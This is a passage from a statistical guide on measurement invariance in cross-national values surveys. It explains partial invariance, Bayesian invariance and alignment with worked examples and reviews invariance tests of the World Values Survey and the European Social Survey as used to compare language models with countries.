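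The intercepts were a bigger problem. Lomazzi freed three of the five, and CFI still fell by another 0.031. Items with free intercepts place no restriction on the countries' averages, so this model required only that the two remaining items give consistent estimates of how far apart the countries are, and those estimates were not consistent enough. These figures do not justify ranking the 57 countries by their average score on the five items.

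The housewife item was the worst of the five. Lomazzi cites an earlier criticism that it asks which way of life is more fulfilling and is only indirectly about gender roles. Someone who believes in equality but has a dull job could easily agree with it. Removing the item did not make the countries comparable, since CFI for the other four items still fell by 0.034 when intercepts were held equal across countries. Lomazzi then removed countries until 27 were left, and accepted a partly scalar model for those. CFI still fell by 0.016 at the last step, more than the article's own limit of 0.01. Whether this partial equality is enough to compare means is a separate question, as is the use of alignment, the alternative method in Lomazzi's title.

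Lomazzi did not report a fully scalar model. Yang and Ma did, and their scale passed the metric test, which requires equal loadings, but failed the scalar test, which also requires equal intercepts. CFI fell from 0.956 to 0.950 at the metric step and to 0.921 at the scalar step. When they kept only the 24 countries with the best individual fit, CFI still fell by 0.020 at the scalar step. In *State responsiveness, collective efficacy and threat perception*, a study of opposition to crime in eight countries, all four scales passed the metric test, but three failed the scalar test. These failures are a problem for agreement scores, which need equal intercepts.

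### Ordered answers and item response theory

The standard equation treats an answer as a continuous quantity, but Lomazzi's respondents had only four options. For ordered options, researchers assume that a continuous response *y\** lies behind each answer and that a series of thresholds κ divides it into the options on the questionnaire:

$$y_{ijc} = k \quad \text{if} \quad \kappa_{k-1,jc} < y^*_{ijc} < \kappa_{k,jc}$$

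A question with four answer options has three thresholds between them, and scalar invariance means these thresholds, rather than a single intercept, are equal across countries. In Sokolov's simulations, one item has thresholds of −0.8, 0 and 0.8. If *y\** has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, 21% of people choose the highest option. Suppose that option is "strongly disagree", and a translator makes it harsher, so the top threshold moves to 1.15, the largest shift in Sokolov's most unequal condition. The share drops to 12.5%, although nobody's attitude has changed. An intercept cannot describe this change because it moves all the thresholds together. This matters for scores such as the Jensen-Shannon distance, which use the share of people who chose each option.

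Researchers can set the thresholds equal first, then the loadings and intercepts, as in *Social support and online interaction and their links to psychosocial well‐being*, a study of Nordic adolescents. This method needs enough answers in every category. In 23 of Sokolov's 81 conditions, the software failed to fit the configural model for more than a tenth of the data sets, often because some categories were empty. On the homosexuality item, any estimate of Jordan's upper thresholds would depend on only a handful of people's answers. Sokolov also recommends a stricter limit on the fall in CFI for this method, no more than 0.005.

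Designers of school tests arrived at a nearly identical model from another direction, called item response theory. Its version for ordered answers is the graded response model, which gives the probability that a person with construct score η chooses option *k* or higher:

$$P(y \ge k \mid \eta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\eta - b_k)}}$$

The discrimination *a* sets how steeply this probability rises with the construct, so it corresponds to the loading. The location $b_k$ is the construct score at which half of respondents choose *k* or higher, so it corresponds to a threshold. For a standardised loading λ and a threshold κ, the conversion is $a = \lambda/\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$ and $b = \kappa/\lambda$, apart from a constant that adjusts for the slightly different shape of the curve.

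In this tradition, researchers usually test one item at a time for differential item functioning. The differential functioning is uniform if the item's locations differ between countries but its discrimination does not, so that people in one country give higher answers than people in another with the same construct score, whatever that score is. It is non-uniform if the discrimination differs, so that the gap between countries changes with the construct score and may reverse. A simple test predicts the answer to an item from the person's total score on the scale, their country, and the product of the two. An effect of country points to uniform differential functioning, and an effect of the product points to non-uniform differential functioning.

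### Distortions that the test cannot detect

All these methods compare items with one another, so they miss any distortion that affects every item alike. Suppose that something in country *c* changes the mean of each item by $\lambda_j\delta_c$, an amount proportional to the item's loading. The country's means are then

$$\bar{y}_{jc} = \tau_j + \lambda_j\delta_c + \lambda_j\bar{\eta}_c = \tau_j + \lambda_j(\bar{\eta}_c + \delta_c)$$

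The data contain only the sum of the true average $\bar{\eta}_c$ and the distortion $\delta_c$. A scalar model fits perfectly and returns this sum as the country's average construct score.

In the invented example of countries A and B, one item had a loading of 0.8 and an intercept half a point lower in B. If the construct had four such items, all with the same fault, the scalar model would fit and would put B's average construct score at −1.125 instead of the true −0.5. A researcher relying on it would conclude that the model answering 3.8 is closer to A by 0.9 points and that all of this gap reflects a real difference in the construct, when 0.5 points come from measurement. Unequal loadings make the fault only slightly easier to detect. If half the items had loadings of 0.8 and the other half 0.6, a scalar model could still absorb all but about 0.06 to 0.08 points of the half-point shift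 on each item.

Lomazzi's five statements are open to this kind of distortion because agreeing with any of them counts as the traditional answer. If people in one country tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, they will seem more traditional on all five, and this could have happened even if the statements had passed the test.

If a distortion affects most of the items but not all, the test can flag an unaffected item. If three of four items had lower intercepts in B, the fourth would look unusually high there and the modification indices would flag it, so a researcher who dropped it would be discarding the only sound item.

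In factor analysis, a real difference in values can also look like a measurement fault. The World Values Survey asks whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable, and a researcher might use the three items to measure sexual permissiveness. If people in one country condemned homosexuality more than their views on abortion and divorce would suggest, the homosexuality item would have a lower intercept there. That would distort a comparison of general permissiveness, but in a study of attitudes to homosexuality, the lower intercept could be the difference the researcher wants to measure.

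### Short scales and single questions

How much a test can reveal depends on the number of items. In each country, *k* items give *k*(*k* + 1)/2 variances and covariances, from which a model with one construct must estimate 2*k* parameters. With five items, there are 15 variances and covariances and 10 parameters, which leaves five degrees of freedom per country and explains the 285 in Lomazzi's configural model. Four items leave two degrees of freedom per country, and three leave none, so a three-item configural model always fits perfectly, whatever people answered. This happened with three of the four scales in *State responsiveness, collective efficacy and threat perception*, where RMSEA was 0 and CFI was 1, and the researchers had to assume configural invariance. They could still test the later steps, because requiring parameters to be equal across countries adds restrictions.

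With only two items, the model has four parameters but just three variances and covariances to estimate them from, so a researcher cannot estimate it from those items alone. The European Social Survey has two portraits for each of nine values and three for the tenth, universalism. In *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, Davidov (2008) analysed all the values together and used the correlations between them as the missing information. With so few items per value, neighbouring values were hard to tell apart, and the model he could compare across countries had seven values instead of ten.

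A single item cannot be tested, because its one mean and one variance per country are too few to estimate the equation's intercept, loading, average construct score and two variances. The Nordic study left a question about people known only online out of its factor analysis for this reason. Most comparisons of models with countries nevertheless rest on single questions. Durmus and colleagues, for instance, enter each of their 2,556 questions into the agreement score separately. Averaging over that many questions removes random distortions, but not a national answering habit that shifts responses to hundreds of them in the same direction.

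The choice of questions may add to the problem. For a benchmark based on the World Values Survey, Johnson preferred the ten items of the cultural map and others that correlate strongly with its axes, and skipped items on which countries hardly differ. This suits a benchmark meant to tell cultures apart. But countries can differ on an item because their values differ or because the item's intercept does, so choosing items with large differences may also favor those with large distortions.

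Evidence about single questions has to come from outside the questionnaire. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* could compare survey programmes because most of its countries took part in more than one, and it found that the programmes gave different pictures of the same country. Such a check can expose a faulty questionnaire, but it misses any distortion that a country's respondents carry from one survey to the next. According to the study, comparisons within a country are safer, for example between graduates and people who left school early. A shift that affects both groups equally does not change the difference between them, but it still changes how far each group appears to be from a model.

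## Comparing countries when exact equality fails

Tests of scalar invariance usually fail in studies with many groups, such as dozens of countries, as Marsh notes in *What to do when scalar invariance fails* (2016). Researchers who still want to compare averages must work out how much of each difference comes from attitudes and how much from the items. The answers alone cannot separate the two, because a lower construct average and lower item intercepts can produce the same recorded means. Every remedy therefore needs an assumption about the pattern of item bias, as Wallin and Huang explain in *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the field.

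An invented example shows how much the assumption matters. Three items measure one construct, each with a loading of 0.8 in both countries. The true average construct score is 0 in country A and −0.5 in country B. All three intercepts are 3.0 in country A, but a harsh translation lowers the third by 0.6 in country B.

| Recorded mean | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
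| Country B | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Difference | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

A scalar model attributes all the differences to attitudes. If the items are equally noisy, it divides the average difference of −0.6 by the loading and places B at −0.75, which is 1.5 times its true distance from A.

### Partial invariance

Partial invariance keeps the parameters of some items equal across countries and frees those of the rest to vary. The researcher supplies the survey answers and decides which items to trust. The model then estimates average construct scores from the trusted items, and how far each freed item departs from the trusted items. In the example, freeing the third intercept leaves two items that both correctly place B at −0.5.

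By convention, at least two items should have equal loadings and intercepts across countries. One trusted item is enough to calculate an average, but a second is needed to check it, and even two items that agree may have the same fault.

The result depends on which items the researcher trusts. If the researcher trusts only the third item, B's average becomes −1.25, and the two sound items seem to have intercepts that are 0.6 too high. This model fits the data exactly as well as the correct one. Wallin and Huang give a similar example with five yes-or-no items, three of them sound and two shifted by 0.6 and 0.8. Trusting the item shifted by 0.8 raises the group's average by 0.8 and makes all three sound items look faulty.

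Researchers often select items by testing whether they work equally across countries, removing the one that departs most from equality, and repeating the test until the remaining items agree. Wallin and Huang warn that a stable set may still contain unsound items. The usual confidence intervals are also unreliable after this process, because they are calculated as if the researcher had fixed the set in advance.

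The method works better with a few countries than with several dozen. With 50 countries, there are 1,225 pairs to compare on every item, and a different item may be faulty in each country. In Lomazzi's study of 57 countries, even freeing three of the five gender items was not enough.

### Approximate Bayesian invariance

Instead of sorting items into sound and faulty ones, a researcher can allow every intercept to differ slightly. In a Bayesian model, a prior distribution states which values are plausible before the analyst sees the data. For approximate invariance, the prior on country *c*'s departure from the common intercept of item *j* is

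$$\delta_{jc} \sim N(0, \omega^2)$$

with a small variance ω². A variance of 0.01 means that the researcher expects 95% of the departures to be within about 0.2 of zero. Loadings can have a prior of the same kind. The model returns construct averages with their uncertainty, and estimates of all the departures.

This works if the faults are small and go in both directions, since they then largely cancel within each country. It works badly when one fault is large. A normal prior penalises the square of each departure, so one departure of 0.6 is less plausible under it than several moderate ones. In the example with large samples, the model would divide the fault among the items, with departures of +0.2, +0.2 and −0.4, and leave B at −0.75, which is no better than the scalar model. The results can also change with the width of the prior, especially when the data contain little information about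 the common scale, so Wallin and Huang recommend checking this sensitivity.

### Alignment

Alignment is designed for the opposite situation, in which most parameters are nearly equal and a few are far off. Asparouhov and Muthén introduced it in 2014, and a companion article, Muthén and Asparouhov's *IRT studies of many groups* (2014), explains the reasoning. The researcher starts from the configural model, with every country's average construct score set to 0 and its variance to 1. Call the resulting loadings and intercepts $\lambda^0_{jc}$ and $\tau^0_{jc}$. For any other choice of average $\bar\eta_c$ and variance $\psi_c$, the parameters

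$$\lambda_{jc} = \frac{\lambda^0_{jc}}{\sqrt{\psi_c}}, \qquad \tau_{jc} = \tau^0_{jc} - \bar\eta_c\,\frac{\lambda^0_{jc}}{\sqrt{\psi_c}}$$

fit the data equally well. Alignment searches for the averages and variances that make the parameters as similar as possible across countries, by minimising

$$F = \sum_j \sum_{c<c'} w_{cc'}\bigl[f(\lambda_{jc}-\lambda_{jc'}) + f(\tau_{jc}-\tau_{jc'})\bigr], \qquad f(x) = \sqrt{\sqrt{x^2+\epsilon}}$$

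Here *w* is a weight that depends on the sample sizes of the two countries, and ε is a tiny number, such as 0.0001, that keeps the curve smooth near zero. Apart from ε, *f* is the square root of the size of the difference. One difference of 0.6 therefore adds 0.77 to the total, while six differences of 0.1 add 1.90. Squaring the differences would reverse the order, giving 0.36 and 0.06. Because the square root rises steeply near zero and then flattens, minimizing the total tends to produce a few large differences rather than many small ones.

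In the example, the loadings are equal and attitudes vary by the same amount within each country, so we only have to choose B's average. The table compares three candidates and leaves out ε.

| Average for B | Remaining intercept differences | Sum of squares | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0, 0, −0.6 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| −0.75 | +0.2, +0.2, −0.4 | 0.24 | 1.53 |
| −1.25 | +0.6, +0.6, 0 | 0.72 | 1.55 |

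Alignment moves B from the scalar model's −0.75 to the correct −0.5 and identifies the third item as faulty. In answer points, B's average over the three items rises from 2.4 to 2.6. A language model that averages 3.8 on these items is closer to A than to B by 0.6 points before alignment and 0.4 after, so a third of the regional gap came from the translation.

Alignment gives the wrong answer when most items share a fault. If the translation had also lowered the second item by 0.6, the smallest loss would be at −1.25, and alignment would flag the only sound item as faulty. The plain average of the three items would give −1.0, which is also wrong but closer to the truth. Muthén and Asparouhov acknowledge this failure, noting that the simplest solution need not be the true one.

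Muthén and Asparouhov based their guidance on how many unequal parameters are tolerable on simulations. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications* (2021), the original simulations used five items, between 2 and 60 groups, and 100 or 1,000 people per group. With 60 groups of 1,000 people, the results were satisfactory as long as no more than 20% of the parameters were unequal. Further simulations tested whether alignment recovered the order of the groups, for which Muthén and Asparouhov required a correlation of at least 0.98 between true and estimated averages. Some conditions with more than 20% unequal parameters met this standard. They therefore suggest 25% as a rough limit, and running a simulation tailored to the survey when the share is higher.

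They tested the rule on 17 civic knowledge questions that 14-year-olds in 14 countries had answered in 1999 and 2009. Treating each country in each year as a separate group, they found that 33% of the thresholds and 11% of the loadings were unequal, an average of 22%. This average understates the problem for comparing means, which depends more on thresholds than on loadings. A tailored simulation nevertheless gave a correlation of 0.996.

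Such a simulation cannot reveal whether alignment has mistaken the faulty items for the sound ones, because it generates artificial data from the parameters that alignment has just estimated. If alignment has made this mistake, the simulated countries will contain it too, and the correlation can still be excellent. The simulation can show whether the samples are large enough and the estimated faults few enough. *Investigating the Applicability of Alignment* found minimum sample sizes of 150 to 350 people per group in its simulations, which most national surveys exceed.

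Some newer methods minimise the sum of absolute differences. With equal loadings, this amounts to relying on the median item, which also puts B at −0.5 in the example. This fails when the median item is faulty. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), which proposes a new way of ranking countries on school tests, criticises alignment for not directly estimating item-specific faults. It also notes that alignment needs its own assumption to converge on the right answer.

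### A separate intercept for every question in every country

Alignment needs people who have answered several items on the same construct. Many international data sets contain one or two relevant questions per survey, and the questions change from year to year. Christopher Claassen's 2019 models of public opinion handle this case. They start from the number of people in each survey who gave the supportive answer, for instance that democracy is the best system, and do not need individual responses. In simplified form, the share π of supportive answers to item *j* in country *c* and year *t* follows

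$$\ln\frac{\pi_{jct}}{1-\pi_{jct}} = \tau_j + \delta_{jc} + \lambda_j\,\bar\eta_{ct}, \qquad \delta_{jc} \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The item-by-country intercept $\delta_{jc}$ raises or lowers the answers to one question in one country. The model estimates how much these intercepts vary, and it assumes that a country's opinion changes little from one year to the next. It returns a yearly average for each country, with an uncertainty range.

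The key assumption is that a country's item effects are random and centred on zero, so the faults of ten questions largely cancel. With only one question, the model cannot separate an unusual public from an unusual translation, and it divides the deviation between them according to how much each usually varies. A fault that lowers the answers to every question in a country is counted entirely as opinion. Comparing changes over time is safer than comparing levels, because a constant fault cancels out when researchers repeat the same question.

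*Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* instead gives each item the same parameters everywhere. The paper tests this assumption by refitting the model in each of five world regions and correlating the items' discriminations, the counterpart of loadings, between regions. The median correlation was 0.91 for anti-elite sentiment, 0.57 for economic views and only 0.28 for social liberalism. An item that separates social liberals from conservatives well in one region may therefore barely separate them in another.

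They also estimated how far each survey programme shifts the answers it collects. Adjusting for this moved the median country by 0.17 standard deviations on social liberalism, and the new order of countries correlated at 0.91 with the old one. They used the adjustment only to show how far a country's place might move, because it also absorbs differences in sampling and fieldwork. With fixed item parameters, any new respondent can be scored on the human scale, and a companion study has placed 65 language models on it this way. Those positions depend on the same assumption of common parameters.

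### Measuring how much damage a fault does

A failed test shows that parameters differ, but not whether the difference is large enough to matter. Christopher Nye and Fritz Drasgow proposed a measure for single items in 2011, called dMACS. It is the typical distance between the answers that an item would get from the same people under two countries' parameters, divided by the standard deviation of the answers. For country B compared with A,

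$$d_{\mathrm{MACS}} = \frac{1}{s_j}\sqrt{\int \bigl[(\tau_{jB}-\tau_{jA}) + (\lambda_{jB}-\lambda_{jA})\,\eta\bigr]^2 f_B(\eta)\,d\eta}$$

where $s_j$ is the pooled standard deviation and $f_B$ is the distribution of construct scores in B. With equal loadings it is just the intercept shift in standard deviations. If answers to the third item in the example have a standard deviation of 1.2, its dMACS is 0.5.

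Squaring removes the sign, so dMACS does not show which country a fault favours or whether faults cancel out. To find out, researchers need to add up the signed shifts. In the example, the shift of −0.6 on one item lowers the average of three by 0.2 points, and an opposite shift on another item would cancel it. Both measures also depend on which items the researcher trusts. If the third item had been the trusted one, its dMACS would be 0 and the two sound items would have 0.5 each. Wallin and Huang add that researchers should not apply one method's cut-offs between small and large effects to another method.

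Daniel Oberski's expected change in the quantity of interest, published in 2014, starts from the conclusion that a researcher wants to draw. That might be a difference between two countries' averages, or the link between education and tolerance. After fitting a model with equal parameters, the researcher calculates for each restriction how much the quantity would change without it:

$$\text{expected change in } Q \approx \frac{\partial Q}{\partial \delta}\times\text{expected change in } \delta$$

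Here *Q* is the quantity of interest and δ is the difference that the restriction sets to zero. The first factor is how strongly *Q* responds to δ. Software estimates both factors without fitting a new model each time. A clearly false restriction can stay if it has almost no effect on the conclusion.

The regional gap is what matters when studying a Western tilt. In the example, the language model is 0.6 points closer to A than to B under a scalar model. Freeing the third intercept would reduce this gap to 0.4, while freeing either of the others would raise it to 0.7. The language model is closer to A in every case, so which single item is faulty affects the size of the gap but not its direction. The method frees one restriction at a time and uses an approximation, so it is less reliable when several items have large faults at once.

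### Trust in scientists across 68 countries

In a 2026 reanalysis, Yang and Ma applied alignment to a survey by Cologna, Mede and colleagues. The survey had asked 69,534 people about four aspects of scientists' trustworthiness: competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. Each aspect was measured with three items. Before using alignment, Yang and Ma tried partial invariance because the scale had failed the scalar test, but the software could not find a solution.

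Yang and Ma then aligned each side separately. They accepted a solution only if fewer than 20% of the parameters were unequal and R², the share of the variation in parameters that differences in the construct itself can explain, was above 0.90. In the main analysis, benevolence and openness passed, but competence and integrity failed and were left out of the aligned score.

Competence failed in one of the six analyses, but this is weak evidence that people in different countries understand it differently. Only 9.8% of its intercepts were unequal, the same share as for benevolence, but its R² was an enormous negative number and its estimated common loadings were zero, which suggests that the calculation broke down. Competence passed in all five other analyses, including one that covered the same 68 countries without survey weights, whereas integrity failed in all six.

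In the new ranking, 62 of the 68 countries changed position, by a median of three places. Uruguay fell from 41st to 56th and the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose from 38th to 26th, while Egypt, India and Nigeria stayed at the top. The overall order still hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.971. Yang and Ma also calculated a score from the six remaining items without aligning them, which separates the effect of alignment from the effect of dropping half the scale.

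| Change in the score | Rank correlation | Countries that moved | Median move | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping two sides | 0.971 | 62 | 3 places | 15 places |
| Aligning the other two | 0.995 | 36 | 1 place | 11 places |
| Both | 0.971 | 62 | 3 places | 15 places |

Most of the movement came from dropping competence and integrity, which changes what the score means. Dropping them also accounted for most of the change in the associations. In the original score, people with populist attitudes to science trusted scientists slightly less, with a standardised coefficient of −0.032. The coefficient was 0.002 with the six remaining items before alignment and 0.001 after it. Across all four sets of predictors, from age and education to national wealth, alignment made no statistically significant difference to the coefficients taken together. This is unsurprising for individual traits,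 because each country had its own baseline in the regressions, which absorbs any fault that shifts all its respondents equally.

These figures probably understate what alignment can do. Yang and Ma replaced the usual loss function with squared differences because R², their main criterion, can be biased under the usual one. But squared differences remove the preference for a few large faults. In the three-item example, they would leave B at −0.75, the same as the plain average. Since the loadings in the trust survey were nearly equal, this version of alignment stayed close to the unaligned scores, as expected. The study shows that the choice of items can matter more than this correction, but it doesn't show how far the standard method would have moved the 68 countries.

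### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the likely pattern of faults as well as on the amount of data. The boundaries in this guide are rough.

| Countries | Items for the construct | Purpose | Method | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about ten | Four or more | Compare averages | Partial invariance | Repeat with other trusted items |
| More than ten | Four or more, most of them sound | Compare averages | Alignment | Simulate, and review the items it trusts |
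| Any number | Four or more, with small faults in both directions | Compare averages | Approximate Bayesian invariance | Vary the width of the prior |
| Dozens | A few per survey, repeated over years | Follow trends | Item-by-country intercepts | Leave out one question at a time |
| Any number | Three or more | Compare associations | Equal loadings | Expected change in the association |
| Any number | One | Compare averages | None of these | Calculate the shift that would reverse the result |
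| Any number | Any number | Forecast recorded answers | No correction | Compare forecasts with new survey data |

With fewer than four items, partial invariance and alignment can still produce an answer, but one more faulty item may be enough to reverse it. Rudnev's tutorial, *Alignment method for measurement invariance* (2019), begins with an acceptable configural model and ends with a simulation. Both steps are worth doing before using the results.

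A researcher can apply such a correction to a comparison with a language model by using each country's corrected construct average to calculate an equated mean for every item. The equated mean can then replace the recorded mean in the agreement score. If the score compares whole distributions, the researcher must also predict the share of people who would choose each answer option. For comparisons that rest on single questions, researchers must group the questions by construct before they can calculate equated means.

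## What tests have found in the values surveys used to judge models

Researchers who compare language models with national populations usually take the human answers from the World Values Survey, but most of the scales that methodologists have tested in it are not comparable worldwide. The value portraits in the European Social Survey are more comparable, because their loadings are roughly equal across countries, though their intercepts usually aren't. Hofstede's Values Survey Module has a more basic fault, because questions meant to measure the same dimension barely correlate with one another.

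### The World Values Survey

The political scientist Christian Welzel built an index of emancipative values from twelve of the survey's questions. It should show how strongly people want authority over their own lives and how far they grant the same to others. The questions form four groups of three:

- autonomy: naming independence and imagination, but not obedience, as qualities that children should learn
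- choice: finding divorce, abortion and homosexuality justifiable
- equality: rejecting the claims that education matters more for a boy, that men should come first when jobs are scarce, and that men make better political leaders
- voice: giving priority to free speech, to more say in government decisions, and to more say at work and in the community

The index grew out of the cultural map's self-expression axis and shares several questions with the map, so faults in the index matter for studies that place models on the map.

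Alemán and Woods tested both the index and the two axes of the map in 2016, using all the survey's data from 1981 to 2014. According to Sokolov's *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018), they concluded that the scales are mostly comparable only among a small number of Western post-industrial societies. Their evidence on emancipative values was limited. They used eleven of the twelve questions and two of the four groups, and covered only four of the ten cultural zones into which Welzel sorts countries by shared history. Three of those four zones were represented by one country each.

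Sokolov extended the test to all ten zones, using the sixth wave of the survey (2010–2014). The index failed at the configural level, meaning that the twelve questions did not form the intended four groups in any zone. In every zone at least one question, and usually two or three, had a standardised loading below 0.30, and some loadings were negative. Several models would not run until Sokolov dropped questions, including the one about men's priority for scarce jobs in three zones, all Western, and the one about free speech in five. Earlier waves gave the same result.

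Part of this failure may come from the method. The autonomy and voice questions ask people to pick a few priorities from a list, so choosing one option makes them less likely to choose the others, and ordinary factor analysis does not suit such answers. But the equality questions have ordinary answer scales and failed too. The supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* also cites a study by Ippel, Gelissen and Moors, who used a method designed for rankings and found that the four-question scale of postmaterialism, which asks about political priorities, was not comparable even across ten Western European countries. This scale is one of the ten measures on the cultural map, so unequal measurement may also affect the order of the Western countries closest to a model.

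Only the choice questions did better, and how much better depends on the test. They clearly failed the exact test. With three questions, the configural model fits perfectly by construction, but CFI fell to 0.911 when Sokolov made the loadings equal and to 0.557 when the intercepts had to be equal as well. The questions passed the approximate Bayesian test, which allows small departures from equality, across the ten zones with a prior variance of 0.01 when divorce was the marker item that fixes the scale. With homosexuality as the marker, they passed only after Sokolov widened the prior variance to 0.05. The wider prior puts 95% of the departures within about 0.44 of zero, compared with 0.2 for the narrower one.

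Sokolov then compared individual countries, using the wider prior. The first three waves and the fifth passed. The fourth failed and the sixth was borderline, and in both, the countries that fitted worst all had Muslim majorities: Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia in the fourth wave, and Bahrain, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Pakistan and Palestine in the sixth. In most of these countries, the homosexuality question had a lower intercept than elsewhere, meaning that people rejected homosexuality more strongly than their views on abortion and divorce would predict. It also had a lower loading, meaning that their answers to the three questions were less closely related.

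Jordan's average of about 1.3 on homosexuality is therefore a poor guide to how permissive Jordanians are in general, though it may still be a good guide to what they think of homosexuality. Sokolov argues that the low intercept mainly reflects religion, since Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but allows abortion and divorce in some circumstances. Some tolerant respondents will hide their opinion from an interviewer, but Sokolov expects this to distort the national average only a little, because the average really is low. That is plausible for Jordan's place in a ranking. But every hidden tolerant answer adds to the distance between Jordan and GPT-4o, and we cannot tell from the three questions how many there are.

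For the choice questions as a group, correcting the scores changes the ranking of countries moderately. The correlation between the raw country averages and those from the Bayesian model was between 0.905 and 0.935 in the third, fifth and sixth waves. In the fourth wave it was 0.817, which means the two sets of scores shared only two-thirds of their variation. Such differences are tolerable in a study that contrasts Sweden with Pakistan, but probably not in one that ranks neighbouring countries by their closeness to a model.

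Other scales from the survey have a mixed record. The five gender items that Lomazzi tested in 59 countries from the sixth wave did not reach even partial scalar invariance. *Can we rate public support for democracy in a comparable way* (Ariely and Davidov, 2011) applied multigroup factor analysis to scales of attitudes to democracy and concluded that they were comparable only to a certain extent, and not across all countries. Sokolov's *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* (2021) examined what people in about sixty countries consider essential to democracy, such as free elections or obedience to rulers. It added approximate Bayesian tests and alignment to the exact test, and alignment recovered some comparability.

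Sokolov's tests of emancipative values use data only up to 2014, while most studies of models use newer data. The latest joint file of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study covers 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories, according to *Context matters for the relationship between national identity and perceived democratic quality*. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* provides newer evidence by pooling the survey with other programmes. It found weak agreement between regions on which items reveal social liberalism. It also found that answers to the question asking people to place themselves between left and right relate to social views differently across countries. In the United States, people further to the right hold more conservative social views, with a correlation of 0.51. In Slovakia they hold slightly more liberal ones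 (−0.20), because people there still associate "left" with the communist regime. A model that gives the average Slovak answer to this question may have little in common with the average Slovak's social views.

The study's ranking of countries by social liberalism looks reliable at both ends. After an adjustment for differences between survey programmes, Spain, Uruguay and Norway stayed at the liberal end, and Jordan, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan stayed at the conservative end.

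### How the cultural map is built

The Inglehart-Welzel map reduces ten measures to two numbers for each country. Tao and colleagues followed the usual procedure, which has four steps:

1. Standardise each measure, so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all respondents.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the ten measures that varies most between respondents, and then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation.
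3. Rotate the two sums so that each measure counts mainly towards one of them.
4. Average each country's respondents on both sums and rescale the results for the chart.

After the rotation, a country's position between traditional and secular-rational values depends mainly on answers about the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, abortion and the qualities wanted in children. Its position between survival and self-expression values depends mainly on answers about happiness, trust, petitions, homosexuality and political priorities.

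Principal component analysis summarises correlations but does not model how answers arise. It produces two axes from any ten correlated measures, whether or not their loadings and intercepts are equal across countries, so a clear map is not evidence of invariance. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, call the two dimensions "validated" because other researchers have found similar structures in later years and in independent studies. This shows that the pattern is stable, but national habits of answering surveys can also persist from wave to wave.

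An analyst can also calculate the axes from country averages, and then they look more orderly still. Welzel and Inglehart have noticed the same thing with emancipative values, whose four groups of questions correlate far more strongly between countries than between individuals. They explain this by random error, which weakens correlations between individuals and disappears when researchers average over a thousand people. This is correct for random error, but a shift in a country's intercept affects all its respondents alike and survives the averaging. Suppose that loadings are equal and that the intercept shifts are unrelated to the construct averages. The covariance between the country means of items *j* and *k* is then

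$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar{y}_{jc}, \bar{y}_{kc}) = \lambda_j\lambda_k\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar{\eta}_c) + \mathrm{Cov}(\tau_{jc}, \tau_{kc})$$

The first term comes from shared values and the second from shared distortions. Country means alone cannot separate the two.

The second term alone can produce an axis. In an invented example, ten questions on ten-point scales have no construct in common. Answers to each question have a standard deviation of 2 within each country. The countries' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, independently for each question. Each country also has a habit that raises or lowers all ten answers by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between countries.

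| Data used | Correlation between two questions | Share of variation on the first axis |
|---|---|---|
| People within one country | 0 | 10% |
| People in all countries together | 0.06 | 15% |
| Country averages | 0.50 | 55% |

A national habit in how people answer surveys can be barely detectable in individual responses, yet produce an axis that accounts for more than half of the variation among country averages. A real value that differed between countries to the same extent would produce exactly the same results. Sokolov made this point about emancipative values with a simulation, and attributes part of the strong correlation between countries to measurement error.

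The real map certainly reflects more than answering habits. Differences in how Swedes and Jordanians use a ten-point scale can't plausibly explain how much they differ on the importance of God. But the map's orderliness doesn't show how much of a given distance is due to values, so a model's position on it is uncertain too. When Abels and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 4 to answer as a typical human, it landed among the Catholic European countries, a result that depends on where the survey has placed those countries. Their main experiment avoids this problem because it forecasts recorded answers. They described individual respondents' values to a model in words and had it predict whole populations' answers to other survey questions.

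### Schwartz's value portraits in the European Social Survey

The European Social Survey has used its 21 portraits since 2002, and they have the best record of the three instruments. In *Bringing values back in*, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) tested them on first-round data from 20 countries, using multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. Configural and metric invariance held. Scalar invariance held only for subsets of the countries, and the article limits comparisons of average values to those subsets.

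Davidov repeated the test with the second round. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, report that in this line of work the seven values that researchers could tell apart reached metric but not scalar invariance. Researchers had to merge neighbours such as tradition and conformity to reduce the original ten values to seven. Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values Scale?*, questioned whether merging them was meaningful and proposed another approach. If the portraits cannot separate tradition from conformity, a study that reports a model's closeness to a country on each of them may be reporting the same result twice.

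Approximate tests have given better results. Zercher and colleagues found in 2015 that universalism, or concern for the welfare of all people and nature, was comparable across countries and over time in the European Social Survey. Cieciuch and colleagues established approximate invariance for a newer questionnaire that measures 19 values with 57 portraits. This second result is weak evidence about the European Social Survey, whose questionnaire has only two or three portraits for each value.

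The World Values Survey has even fewer portraits. According to *Country's value priorities in health crisis*, it used ten in its fifth wave and eleven in its sixth, or about one for each value. Researchers cannot test whether a single item measures a value the same way across countries, so the European results do not apply to model studies that take their Schwartz scores from the World Values Survey.

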